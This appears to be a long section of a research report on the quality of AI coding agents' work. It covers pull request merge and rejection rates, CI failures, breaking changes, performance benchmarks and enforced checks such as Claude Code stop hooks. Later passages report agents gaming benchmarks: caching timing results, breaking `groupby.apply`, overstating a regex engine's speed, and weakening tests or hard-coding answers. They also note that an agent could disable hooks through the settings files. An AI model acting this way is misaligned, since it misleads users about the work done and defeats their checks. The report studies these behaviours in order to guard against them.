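The code itself was the recorded reason in 133 cases, or 22%. Without the abandoned and inaccessible pull requests, the share rises to 40%. Duplicate and abandoned pull requests may contain good code.

It is often unclear why projects reject agents' bug fixes, even though such fixes should restore behavior that everyone agrees on. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects had closed 46.4% of the fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code without merging them. They left out Codex. They read 306 of the rejected fixes and found no clear reason for rejection in 49.3%. Another 17.3% had closed after a period of inactivity. CI failures (6.9%) and incorrect fixes (5.6%) together accounted for one rejection in eight. In another 7.5%, the agent itself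 had failed, for example because a Devin session had died.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) considered only pull requests that a person had commented on, in projects with at least 500 stars. This excludes many abandoned pull requests. Of 353 rejections, 35.7% involved a clear failure by the agent, shown, for example, by a failing test or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work. Another 31.2% had causes in the project's workflow, such as duplicates, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

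These results support the objection that a rejection does not prove a fault, but agents may still be at fault in some of the unexplained rejections, since a maintainer may close an obviously bad change without explanation. If every unexplained rejection in this last sample was due to a fault, the agents' share would be 69% rather than 36%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two.

A merge is equally hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 15.4% of them, a reviewer asked for corrections or made them personally, often to add missing tests or follow the project's conventions. Another 79.1% had no visible feedback. Some of those changes needed none, but others may have been merged without a careful reading. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review.

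### Failed CI checks

Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed check on the last version of a pull request was associated with 15% lower odds of a merge. Suppose a change with no failed checks has a 75% chance of being merged, or odds of 3 to 1. With one failed check, the odds would be 2.55 to 1, a 72% chance, and with five, the chance would be 57%. The analysis controlled for the size of the change but not for the agent or the project, so differences between agents or projects may explain some of the association.

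*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) examined 61,837 CI runs, again from AIDev. Runs for Copilot's pull requests succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 77% for Devin and 72% for Cursor. The samples for Codex (180 runs) and Claude Code (37) are too small to be useful.

Copilot thus had one of the best CI records but the worst merge rate. Passing the checks was evidently not enough to persuade maintainers to merge its changes. Its CI record may also be inflated, because it usually begins a pull request with a commit (a saved set of changes) that alters no files, and a CI run on unaltered code should normally pass.

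Shah and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison, so their figures cannot show whether agents break builds more often than people do. A failed CI run also does not prove that the agent skipped its tests. CI often covers operating systems and services that the agent's own environment lacks, and it can fail because it is misconfigured.

### Pull requests that contain tests

AIDev doesn't record what an agent ran before it opened a pull request, but the changed files show whether it wrote or edited tests. Haque and colleagues found test files in 31% of the pull requests from January 2025 and 52% of those from July, with most of the increase coming late in that period. Codex's share rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while Devin's stayed at about a third and Cursor's reached only 23%.

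The type of work explains some of the differences between agents. Codex touched test files in 55% of its pull requests for new features and 8% of those for documentation. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, these counts miss cases where an agent only ran existing tests.

Projects were no more likely to merge changes that included tests. They merged 85% of Codex's changes with tests and 86% of those without. For Devin, the rates were 44% with tests and 61% without. Changes with tests were also much larger, with a median of 133 lines for Codex, compared with 39 for those without. Reviewers tend to be warier of large changes, so the difference in size could have hidden any advantage from the tests.

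Haque and colleagues found that many of the tests needed more work. Later commits changed the original test files in 59% of Devin's pull requests with early tests, compared with 4% of Codex's. Either the agent or a person may have made those changes. Haque and colleagues did not measure whether the tests could catch a mistake.

### Changes that break other people's code

A breaking change alters part of a program that other code relies on. If an agent renames the shop's `order_total` function or gives it another required input, every program that calls the function the old way will fail. The shop's own tests may still pass, because the agent can update them in the same edit.

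Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched AIDev's Python projects for such changes. They examined 23,333 edits by agents and 36,991 by people, counting each file changed in a commit as one edit. Their program reconstructed the code before and after each edit and looked for 17 patterns, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. Two researchers checked 94 results by hand and agreed with about 95% of them.

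| Task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Restructuring code (refactoring) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine maintenance (chores) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All tasks studied | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents broke compatibility less often overall but more often in maintenance work. The maintenance result is worrying because refactoring should not change a program's behavior. It is also consistent with the frequent regressions in BOBA-Bench.

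The comparison is rough. People's pull requests included an average of 36 edited files, compared with five for agents, so a few very large human changes could have skewed the human rates. Ferdous and colleagues call the changes "potential" breaks because the affected function may have no users. Developers also break compatibility on purpose, and an experienced maintainer is more likely to have the authority to do so. Agents' lower overall rate may partly reflect the smaller jobs people give them.

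### What happens after the merge

Code that works can stay in place, but it may also change for many reasons other than faults. Popescu and colleagues collected about 110,000 pull requests made by five agents and people from June to August 2025. This sample is separate from AIDev and includes unpopular projects. Three quarters of the Codex pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of the human ones.

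The team sampled 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each agent and for people, balanced by the projects' popularity. They checked how many of the added lines were unchanged three days, one week and three weeks later. Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines unchanged after three days. The share was lower for every agent than for people at every interval.

The differences were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between −0.05 and −0.14. An effect size of −0.14 means that, in a random pair of one agent commit and one human commit, the agent's is less durable 14 percentage points more often than it is more durable. Most of the rework happened within days. Time was measured from the commit, not the merge, so some of the rework may have been corrections during review. Reformatting a line or extending it for the next feature also counted as a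 change.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached a more favorable result by following AIDev's merged pull requests for 90 days and comparing them with human ones from the same period. None of the five agents needed significantly more follow-up work per changed line, apart from what the measure itself conceals. It divides the number of later commits to a file by the size of the original change:

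```
churn = 100 × later commits to the most-changed file / lines in the pull request
```

Churn depends on the size of the original change, so five later commits give a churn of 10 after a 50-line change and 1 after a 500-line change. Claude Code had the lowest churn, but its median pull request was also about eight times as large as those of the other agents. Popescu and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking individual lines, but only for three weeks. Their result is better evidence of early rework. Neither study shows how much of the rework fixed bugs.

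Reverts, in which a project undoes a change, are a clearer sign of trouble. Kraishan found them after 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. These rates are uncertain because Kraishan looked for commits to the same file whose messages mentioned a revert, and such a commit could have undone somebody else's work. Codex's rate may also be low partly because its users approve changes before a pull request is created.

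### Security flaws

Code with a security flaw can pass every functional test. Suppose a shop's software looks up orders by pasting the customer's name into a database query. A test with the name "Smith" returns the right orders. An attacker can type a fragment of query language instead of a name and see everyone's orders, but no ordinary test would try that.

Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for patterns of this kind, covering eight classes of weakness, including passwords written into the code and outdated encryption. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, a statistically significant difference. Passwords and similar secrets accounted for much of the difference, appearing in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's.

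Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5%. That figure is based on 241 pull requests, which were larger and so more likely to contain a suspicious line. Per line, the differences between all the agents and people were negligible.

The search doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the code, and it misses flaws that no single line reveals, such as a missing permission check. It is also easy to get wrong, as when an early version of one pattern counted ordinary imports as unsafe file access and inflated that class about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. The results give no sign that agents in 2025 wrote suspicious lines more often than people in the same projects, but they don't show that the agents' code was secure.

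### Maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

All these studies observed whatever agents and users happened to submit. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, instead controlled which changes the maintainers saw. It took solutions to 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that grades with a project's own tests, and ran the study as follows:

1. Five models had attempted the tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.
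2. METR uploaded the patches (sets of code changes) to private copies of three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, as they stood at the time of each issue.
3. Four active maintainers of these projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests.
4. For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once merged.

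The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Reviewers differ in taste and standards change, so maintainers must have rejected some AI patches for these reasons too. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which gives a model with a 34% acceptance rate an adjusted score of 50%.

METR concludes that maintainers would reject "roughly half" of the passing patches even after adjusting for the human baseline. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, put the share at between half and two thirds, depending on the model. That range matches METR's unadjusted results, in which merge rates were a third to a half of test pass rates.

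METR's averages can be used to check both figures. Let g be the average share of tasks on which a model passed the tests, and m the share on which maintainers would also have merged the patch:

```
unadjusted gap:  g − m        = 34.9 points
adjusted gap:    g − m / 0.68 = 24.2 points
```

The solution is g ≈ 58% and m ≈ 23%. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 32% of the human ones. After the adjustment, the shortfall is a little over 40%, so "roughly half" overstates it somewhat and two thirds is too high. The baseline is also uncertain, because with 47 patches the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

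The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or failed to solve the problem. Only the last two mean that the tests missed a fault. GPT-5 did noticeably worse than the Anthropic models on style and project standards. METR does not regard the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review.

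Other features of the design favored the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers had no CI results, though they knew the patches had passed a set of tests.

The blog Entropic Thoughts refitted METR's merge rates and found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, which it took as a sign that models had stopped improving at programming. Five models released up to September 2025 can't support that conclusion. METR's own estimate of the trend depended on which models it included, and later models are much stronger.

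Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark based on a similar idea. More than 20 maintainers helped write its 150 tasks and the criteria a change must meet before they would consider merging it. Cognition reports that its grading accepts 81% fewer bad solutions than SWE-Bench Pro's, and that even the most capable models struggle. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

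### Newer models and the same developers

Comparing agents across projects mixes the effects of the model with those of the people using it. A cleaner comparison became possible in 2026, when a US export control directive cut off all access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its release. Access returned on July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used the model in Claude Code and had to switch, mostly to Claude Opus 4.8.

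Hua compared the share of pull requests that developers who used Fable 5 had merged within seven days when the model was available and when it was suspended. To remove changes that affected everyone, such as a holiday, Hua subtracted the change over the same days among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The remaining difference was 1.4 percentage points in favor of Fable 5, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

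That estimate understates the model's effect because many developers did not return to Fable 5 after the suspension. They had used it for 82% of their pull requests before the suspension and used it for only 27% afterwards. Hua estimates a difference of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0) for pull requests that did use Fable 5. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and was also well ahead in BOBA-Bench.

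Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five releases in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). Among pull requests with automated checks, the share with at least one failure changed by +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0). The newer models may have written better code, but any resulting drop in this share was probably no more than about 1.5 points.

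The merge rate had little room to rise, because in the week before an upgrade developers already got about 95% of their pull requests merged within seven days. Hua examined 2,019 pull requests more closely. The developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. In this sample, a merge shows that the developer was satisfied, whether or not anyone checked the code carefully.

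CI failures depend on the task, though they don't depend on the developer's patience in the same way. Hua suspects that people mostly delegate work the older model could already do, and cites an Anthropic survey in which engineers said they hand over tasks that are easy to verify. Developers showed no sign of moving on to harder work after an upgrade. Their descriptions stayed about as long, and the share of new features did not change.

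This selection affects every study of real pull requests. An agent can have a good record because it writes good code or because its users give it easy jobs, and the record alone doesn't show which. Hua's design controls for differences between developers but not for what they choose to delegate. It also covers only pull requests that name the model, which are about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests.

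Maintainers' decisions may become harder to study as projects restrict who can contribute code. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. The Ghostty terminal project now automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for, and the Ladybird web browser project accepts code only from its own maintainers. A pull request closed under such a rule counts as a rejection even though nobody has read the code, and a project that turns off pull requests disappears from the data.

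## Whether generated code runs fast

A change can pass every test, get merged and still make a program too slow to use. Unit tests usually check outputs on small inputs to keep the suite fast, and neither they nor compilers, type checkers and linters normally measure how long the code takes to run.

### Two functions that pass the same test

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a list of order numbers contains the same number twice. An agent could write either of these functions:

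```python
def has_duplicate(orders):
    for i in range(len(orders)):
        for j in range(len(orders)):
            if i != j and orders[i] == orders[j]:
                return True
    return False

def has_duplicate_fast(orders):
    seen = set()
    for order in orders:
        if order in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(order)
    return False
```

The first function compares every order with every other one, which takes about n² comparisons for n different numbers. The second looks up each number in a set of the numbers already checked. A lookup takes roughly the same time however large the set is, so the total work grows in proportion to n.

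| Orders in the list | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 100 comparisons | 10 lookups |
| 1,000 | about 1 million comparisons | 1,000 lookups |
| 100,000 | about 10 billion comparisons | 100,000 lookups |

Both functions pass a test with ten orders. If Python makes 20 million comparisons a second, the first function takes 5 microseconds for that test and more than eight minutes for 100,000 orders. Programmers write the first function's growth rate as O(n²) and the second's as O(n).

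Timing the functions on two large lists, one twice as long as the other, shows the difference. The first function takes about four times as long on the longer list, and the second about twice as long. In a larger program, a profiler helps find the slow part by recording the time spent in each function. Both methods need a realistic amount of data, since neither function takes noticeable time with ten orders.

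### Measuring agents against experts

Three benchmarks from 2025 test whether agents can make existing code faster. Each task gives the agent an open-source project as it was before a developer sped it up.

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, collected 498 tasks from nine Python projects, including the data libraries NumPy and pandas. A task runs as follows:

1. The agent receives the repository and a workload, a script that uses the project and takes too long.
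2. It edits the code. It can run the workload and the project's tests along the way, within limits of three hours and 100 actions.
3. The harness runs the project's existing tests for the code in question.
4. If they pass, the harness times the workload and divides the agent's speedup by the expert's.

If the expert made the workload 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the agent scores 1.2/5, or 0.24. A change that fails a test scores the same as no change, which here is 1/5, or 0.2.

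*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses 102 tasks and a stricter rule. An agent succeeds only if its code gives correct results and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's version. The agent sees one performance test, but the grading uses several and combines the speedups with a harmonic mean. If a change made one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the more common geometric mean would count it as a tenfold speedup, while the harmonic mean would count it as a fivefold slowdown.

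*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead timed the projects' own unit tests. In each of its 140 tasks, an expert's change had made some of these tests measurably faster. Before those changes, the tests took an average of 0.28 seconds.

Unit tests proved unreliable for measuring speed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the experts' changes three times on each of four types of cloud machine. In SWE-fficiency, 411 of 498 changes met that benchmark's own standard for a real speedup every time, compared with 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf by their own standards. The median gain in SWE-Perf was 0.03%, so small fluctuations in timing could hide it. In the other two benchmarks, the typical expert change cut the running time by more than half.

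### Scores in 2025 and 2026

| Benchmark | Measure | Best score at launch | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | Tasks on which the agent matches the expert | Under 5% (Claude 4) | 41.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| SWE-Perf | Average reduction in running time (experts: 10.9%) | 2.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 3.1% (MiniMax M2.1) |
| SWE-fficiency | Speedup relative to the expert's | 0.157 (GPT-5) | 0.348 (MiniMax M3) |

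The latest GSO score dates from April 2026. The other two are the highest scores that LLM Stats' *SWE-Perf* and *SWE-fficiency* listed in June 2026. All the models in BOBA-Bench are newer than Opus 4.6, so current agents probably do better.

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25% on GSO. The GSO team noticed that earlier models often patched symptoms or stuck to their first idea, while newer ones explored more and tried changes in quicker succession.

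The SWE-fficiency scores make agents look worse than they are. A score of 0.348 suggests that the agent typically achieved a third of the expert's speedup, but the benchmark averages its N tasks with a harmonic mean:

```
score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)
```

Here r is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, with a minimum of 0.001. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks but gets the minimum on one, because the expert made that workload 1,000 times faster and the agent's change broke a test. The score is then 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

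Something close to this happens in practice. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in each agent's score. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.155, although it beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks. The breakdown by Ma and colleagues is easier to interpret:

| Model | Faster than the expert's | Faster, but not as fast as the expert's | Slower than the original | Fails tests |
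|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 34% | 18% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 33% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 32% | 4% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 47% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 34% | 3% | 11% |

Older models often broke the code or slowed it down. By the end of 2025, when a model fell short, it had usually made the code faster, but by less than the expert had.

Chen and colleagues also looked at the best submission from ten agents on each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had proved reliable. It matched the expert on 384 tasks. On the other 66, it typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup. About half of these submissions used the same general kind of optimization as the expert but did not take it as far.

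Choosing the best of ten results overstates what one agent can do. Still, a user with a workload can time several attempts and keep the fastest that passes the tests.

### Shortcuts, wrong places and broken code

Most of the published trajectories come from models from 2024 and 2025. Agents often made a small local improvement when a larger one was possible. In one pandas task, comparisons were slow because the library converted the result into general-purpose Python objects. The expert avoided this conversion and made the workload 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data without missing values, which made it 2.3 times faster.

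Agents also worked on the wrong part of the program. Ma and colleagues found that more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. Agents that fell short of the expert typically stopped after 30 to 50 of the 100 actions they were allowed. They seemed to submit as soon as they had measured some improvement.

Shetty and colleagues observed similar habits in GSO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to speed up the image library Pillow by turning on compiler optimization, which the project already used. It also tried to spread a NumPy text function over several processes, but starting them took more time than they saved. OpenAI's o4-mini avoided the C code that handles much of NumPy's computation. Given ten attempts per task, it solved 21% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4% of the rest.

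Some speedups broke the program. The pandas function `groupby.apply` splits a table into groups and runs a calculation on each. In SWE-fficiency, agents sometimes made it return the table unchanged, which was enough for the workload being timed but broke other code that used the function. Other agents stored the result of one timing run and returned it in the next, until the researchers blocked this.

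Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts at GSO gamed the benchmark in ways its correctness tests missed. The GSO leaderboard now includes a second score that penalizes such attempts.

Agents could also find algorithmic improvements. In one GSO task, o4-mini rewrote the code that read image files so that it loaded only the essential information instead of decompressing every frame. This reduced the work from O(n²) to O(n), whereas the human developer had only added a simple check.

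### Rejected pull requests and successful optimizations

In real projects, maintainers merged 55% of agents' pull requests for performance work, the lowest rate for any type of work. Ehsani and colleagues calculated this figure from only 340 pull requests, about 1% of their data. But performance had the lowest merge rate for four of the five agents, ranging from 68% for Codex to 27% for Copilot. The fifth, Claude Code, had only three such pull requests.

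Luu, who ran the Zstd experiment, is much more positive in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (2026), arguing that people who know nothing about performance can now generally get decent speed if they use agents sensibly. Luu gives the example of Jamie Brandon, a performance engineer who worked on an exercise Anthropic had used to test job applicants and then let Claude continue. Claude got a much better result, partly with ideas Brandon had not yet had time to try. This was a single case, and Claude could build on Brandon's work.

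These observations describe different generations of agents. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and in May 2025 the best model on GSO matched the expert on fewer than 5% of tasks. Luu says optimization became cheap in about November 2025. *What happened in december 2025 or how I got a 40x speedup?* (2026) describes giving successive models the same request to speed up a small programming language for 15 months, with little success until November or December 2025.

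Luu's claim is about bounded problems, in which the agent knows what to speed up and can measure the result. GSO's tasks are of this kind. The prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, tells the agent to time the script, edit the code, rebuild it and time it again, so GSO scores don't show whether agents would measure speed unprompted.

A maintainer who receives a performance pull request may have no such workload, but still has to decide whether the gain is real and worth the extra complexity. This would help explain the low merge rate, but nobody has tested it on these pull requests.

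Experimental evidence suggests that speed measurements help agents write faster code. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to speed up short, calculation-heavy routines. Some agents could submit a version to a scoring tool, which reported its speedup on secret inputs. On a set of 40 routines, agents without the tool wrote code that was on average 0.88 times as fast as the code from agents with it, though they used about 40% fewer tokens. Agents with the tool did equally well when they had only one chance to submit a final answer, so extra chances do not explain the difference.

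The experiment used two open models, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B. If agents without the tool timed the code themselves, these results understate the value of measurement.

Mature projects can also offer a bounded problem if they have a benchmark and good tests. Willison describes a pull request that made a 20-year-old codebase 53% faster on its benchmarks through many small improvements. The project had 974 unit tests to check that its existing behavior still worked.

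### When the measurement misleads

Agents can improve a program's benchmark results without making it faster for its users. In *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026), Luu describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol work for a month on a regex engine, a program that finds text matching a pattern. Luu told it not to tailor the engine to the benchmark but otherwise hardly supervised it.

The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as a leading one. On a second benchmark, which the agent had not seen, the engine was ten times slower, and some searches took too long to finish. After Luu told the agent that it would also have to do well on a hidden benchmark, the gap on that benchmark shrank to a factor of 2.4.

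Even the original result was wrong, because the agent had changed how the benchmark ran. With the proper set-up, its engine was 1.5 times slower than its rival. Luu later found that for one pattern, the engine reported the number of matches without reading the text.

Budanaz and colleagues guard against such tricks by timing each program repeatedly on fresh inputs and counting a speedup only if it is statistically significant. In a trial with fixed inputs, one program appeared to be 5,309 times faster because it stored earlier results, but it was 20 times faster on fresh inputs.

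Results also vary between attempts. In 20 identical runs on one text-search routine, the model Qwen3.8-27B produced code that ranged from half the speed of the original to 100 times its speed. A single attempt is therefore a poor measure of how much faster a routine could become.

An agent that isn't given a workload has to write its own, and it may measure the wrong thing. Ma and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the experts' changes and asked it to write workloads that would demonstrate the speedup. In 47% of cases, the expert's change made no significant difference to how fast the model's workload ran. An agent that timed the shop's two functions on ten orders would likewise find no difference worth acting on.

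## Checks that the agent cannot skip

An agent that times its own code may choose the wrong workload, and one that tests its own code may choose the wrong tests or stop while a test is failing. A team can remove part of that choice by having the harness or a server run the check, whatever the model decides. This doesn't make the check better at finding mistakes, and an agent that cannot finish without passing it may look for a way around it.

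### Asking, judging and blocking

Anthropic describes several ways to hold Claude Code to a check. They take more effort to set up as they get stricter:

- **A prompt.** The user asks the agent to run the type checker and keep working until it passes. The model can still stop early.
- **A goal condition.** The user sets a condition with the command `/goal`, for example that mypy reports no errors. A separate evaluator judges the condition after every turn, and Claude keeps working until it holds. If Claude stalls, Claude Code eventually ends the run with the goal unmet.
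- **A stop hook.** Claude Code runs a script whenever the model is about to finish. If the script reports a failure, the turn continues.

Anthropic calls the instructions in CLAUDE.md "advisory" and hooks "deterministic". The model can miss an instruction or treat it as irrelevant, and Anthropic warns that Claude ignores rules when the file gets too long. The harness, an ordinary program, runs the hook every time.

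A hook can also let a model decide. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a prompt hook sends a question to a Claude model (Haiku, a small one, by default), which answers yes or no without running anything. An experimental agent hook can read files and run commands for up to 50 steps. Models are bad at judging whether code is correct, as the BOBA-Bench reviews showed. Judging whether the tests passed is much easier, but a script can do that with less compute and without guessing.

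### A failing type check sends the agent back

Suppose the shop's developers want a type check before every finish. They save this script and register it as a stop hook:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
cd "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"
if ! report=$(mypy shop 2>&1); then
  echo "$report" >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

A user then asks for a message that tells customers how much more they must spend to get free shipping. The agent writes this function:

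```python
def shipping_message(price: int) -> str:
    missing = 5000 - price
    if missing > 0:
        return missing
    return "Free shipping"
```

The run continues as follows:

1. The model replies that the message is ready and requests no tool. Without a hook, the run would end here.
2. Claude Code runs the script. Mypy reports `Incompatible return value type (got "int", expected "str")`, because the function returns a number where it promised text.
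3. The script passes on the report and ends with exit code 2. An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and for Claude Code a 2 means "block".
4. Claude Code keeps the turn open and gives the report to the model.
5. The model changes the line to return a sentence with the amount in euros, and again replies that it has finished.
6. The script runs a second time. Mypy finds nothing, the exit code is 0, and the turn ends.

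The user never sees the faulty version. But the function still compares the list price with 50 euros, so a member who orders goods listed at 52 euros and pays 46.80 sees "Free shipping" and is then charged for shipping. The type check would pass no matter how often the hook ran it.

### How a turn can end with the check still failing

A hook's exit code is easy to get wrong. Mypy, Ruff and pytest all return 1, the usual failure code on Linux, when they find a problem. But Claude Code treats any code other than 0 and 2 as a fault in the hook, shows an error notice and lets the agent finish. A hook that only runs `mypy shop` would therefore run every time but never block anything. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* (2026) calls this the biggest trap in the system.

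Claude Code also overrides a stop hook that has blocked the agent from finishing eight times in a row without progress, and ends the turn with a warning. Users can raise this limit. In July 2025, Anthropic's documentation still made hook authors responsible for preventing endless runs. The input Claude Code passes to the script shows whether the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook, and the current guide recommends that the script exit early if so. A script that follows this advice sends the agent back once, then lets it finish even if the type check still fails.

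The main drawback of a stop hook is the time it takes. It runs whenever Claude finishes a response, even if the agent only answered a question. If the shop's complete test suite takes four minutes, eight blocks add up to 32 minutes of testing alone. A hook script has a default limit of ten minutes, so a suite like opshin's, which takes more than 20, needs a longer limit or a smaller selection of tests.

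An agent with permission to edit Claude Code's settings files may also be able to disable the hook, because one setting turns off all hooks and Claude Code normally picks up changes to these files during a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* says that an organization's administrators can define hooks in managed settings that users and projects cannot switch off. The script and the type checker's configuration need protection too, since a change to either can make the check more lenient.

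### Checks before a merge

GitHub and similar sites let maintainers block a pull request from merging until its CI checks pass. The maintainers choose the checks, and the agent cannot end them early. The checks run on a fresh machine, so they can expose code that works only in the agent's own environment.

The disadvantage of CI is that feedback comes later. Anthropic points out that CI results arrive minutes after the work and a tester's findings days after it. It recommends local checks so that the agent can fix mistakes before a person sees them. A team can use both by running a quick type check in the stop hook and the full test suite in CI.

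A merge gate works only where a project has turned it on. In the pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues studied, failed checks lowered the odds of a merge but evidently did not always prevent one. CI also normally runs the pull request's version of the tests, so if the agent has changed a test to match its mistake, only someone who reads the changes will notice.

### Tests the agent may not edit

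Protected tests address that weakness. Anthropic recommends this order for fixing a bug:

1. Write a test that reproduces the bug, run it, and confirm that it fails for the expected reason. The agent can do this on request.
2. Commit the test.
3. Ask the agent to make the test pass without editing it, and add a hook that blocks edits to test files during the task.

In the shop example, somebody who knows the rule would correct the agent's third test to require a price of 51.80 euros instead of 46.80 for a member's 52-euro order. The test would then fail, and the agent would have to change the function. Anthropic calls a test that existed before the fix and that the agent could not rewrite "proof the bug is gone". Such a test is good evidence, but only for the inputs it covers.

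A hook that runs only when Claude uses its editing tools misses changes the agent makes with terminal commands. To catch these, Anthropic suggests a stop hook that checks all changed files at the end of each turn. Reviewers can also reject any fix that changes a test.

Locking a test helps only if the test is correct. If the shop had locked the agent's original third test, every later agent would have had to preserve the mistake. Some requests also make old tests obsolete. In BOBA-Bench, Claude Fable 5 broke correct code to satisfy two outdated tests, and a lock would push other agents to do the same. Locking tests therefore suits bug fixes better than changes to the rules.

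| Check | Who writes it | Can the agent avoid or change it? | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | User or vendor | Yes, by ignoring it | Almost no set-up | Whatever the agent decides not to test |
| Goal condition | User | It cannot skip the evaluation | An evaluation after every turn | Anything outside the condition, and the evaluator's own errors |
| Stop hook | Developers, or an agent at their request | It cannot skip the script, but may be able to edit it | A full run at every stop | Whatever the script does not test, and failures after the limit |
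| CI as a merge gate | Maintainers | It cannot skip the gate, but may change the tests in its pull request | Minutes of waiting | Mistakes the project's tests do not cover |
| Protected tests | Somebody who settles the expected result before the fix | Not if the lock covers terminal commands | Time to write and review a test first | Other inputs, and mistakes in the test itself |

### Passing the check without doing the work

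An agent that must pass a check can fix the code, but it can also weaken the check or write code that handles only the tested cases. Researchers call the last two reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model can settle on an unintended solution because it earns a high reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also counts skipping a verification step as reward hacking. A stop hook prevents the agent from skipping the check, but doesn't prevent it from weakening the check or writing code that handles only the tested cases.

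In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before the agents could see any other submissions, 33% cheated. An agent with a stop hook is in a similar position, because it can end its turn once the hook's script passes. The rate depends heavily on how easy it is to cheat on a task, so it can't be applied to ordinary projects.

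Cheats can spread between agents even after a reviewer rejects them. Vaid's agents shared a record of submissions, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, compared with 94% after seeing an accepted one. Teams whose agents can read each other's work may therefore need to hide rejected cheats as well as block them.

User complaints, however, are more often about overeagerness than test tampering. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A model labeled 45 reports (1.2%) as test tampering and 1,566 (43.4%) as overeagerness. Nobody verified the reports, and the collection doesn't show how many sessions went well. Users are also more likely to notice a deleted file than a test that has become easier to pass.

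Clear cases of cheating are fairly easy to detect if somebody looks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily edit the tests or hard-code the expected answers. A model judging the results was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, and hidden tests added little. Models may be better at this than at reviewing code for correctness because a rewritten test or hard-coded answer is visible in the change itself, while code based on a misread rule looks like ordinary code.

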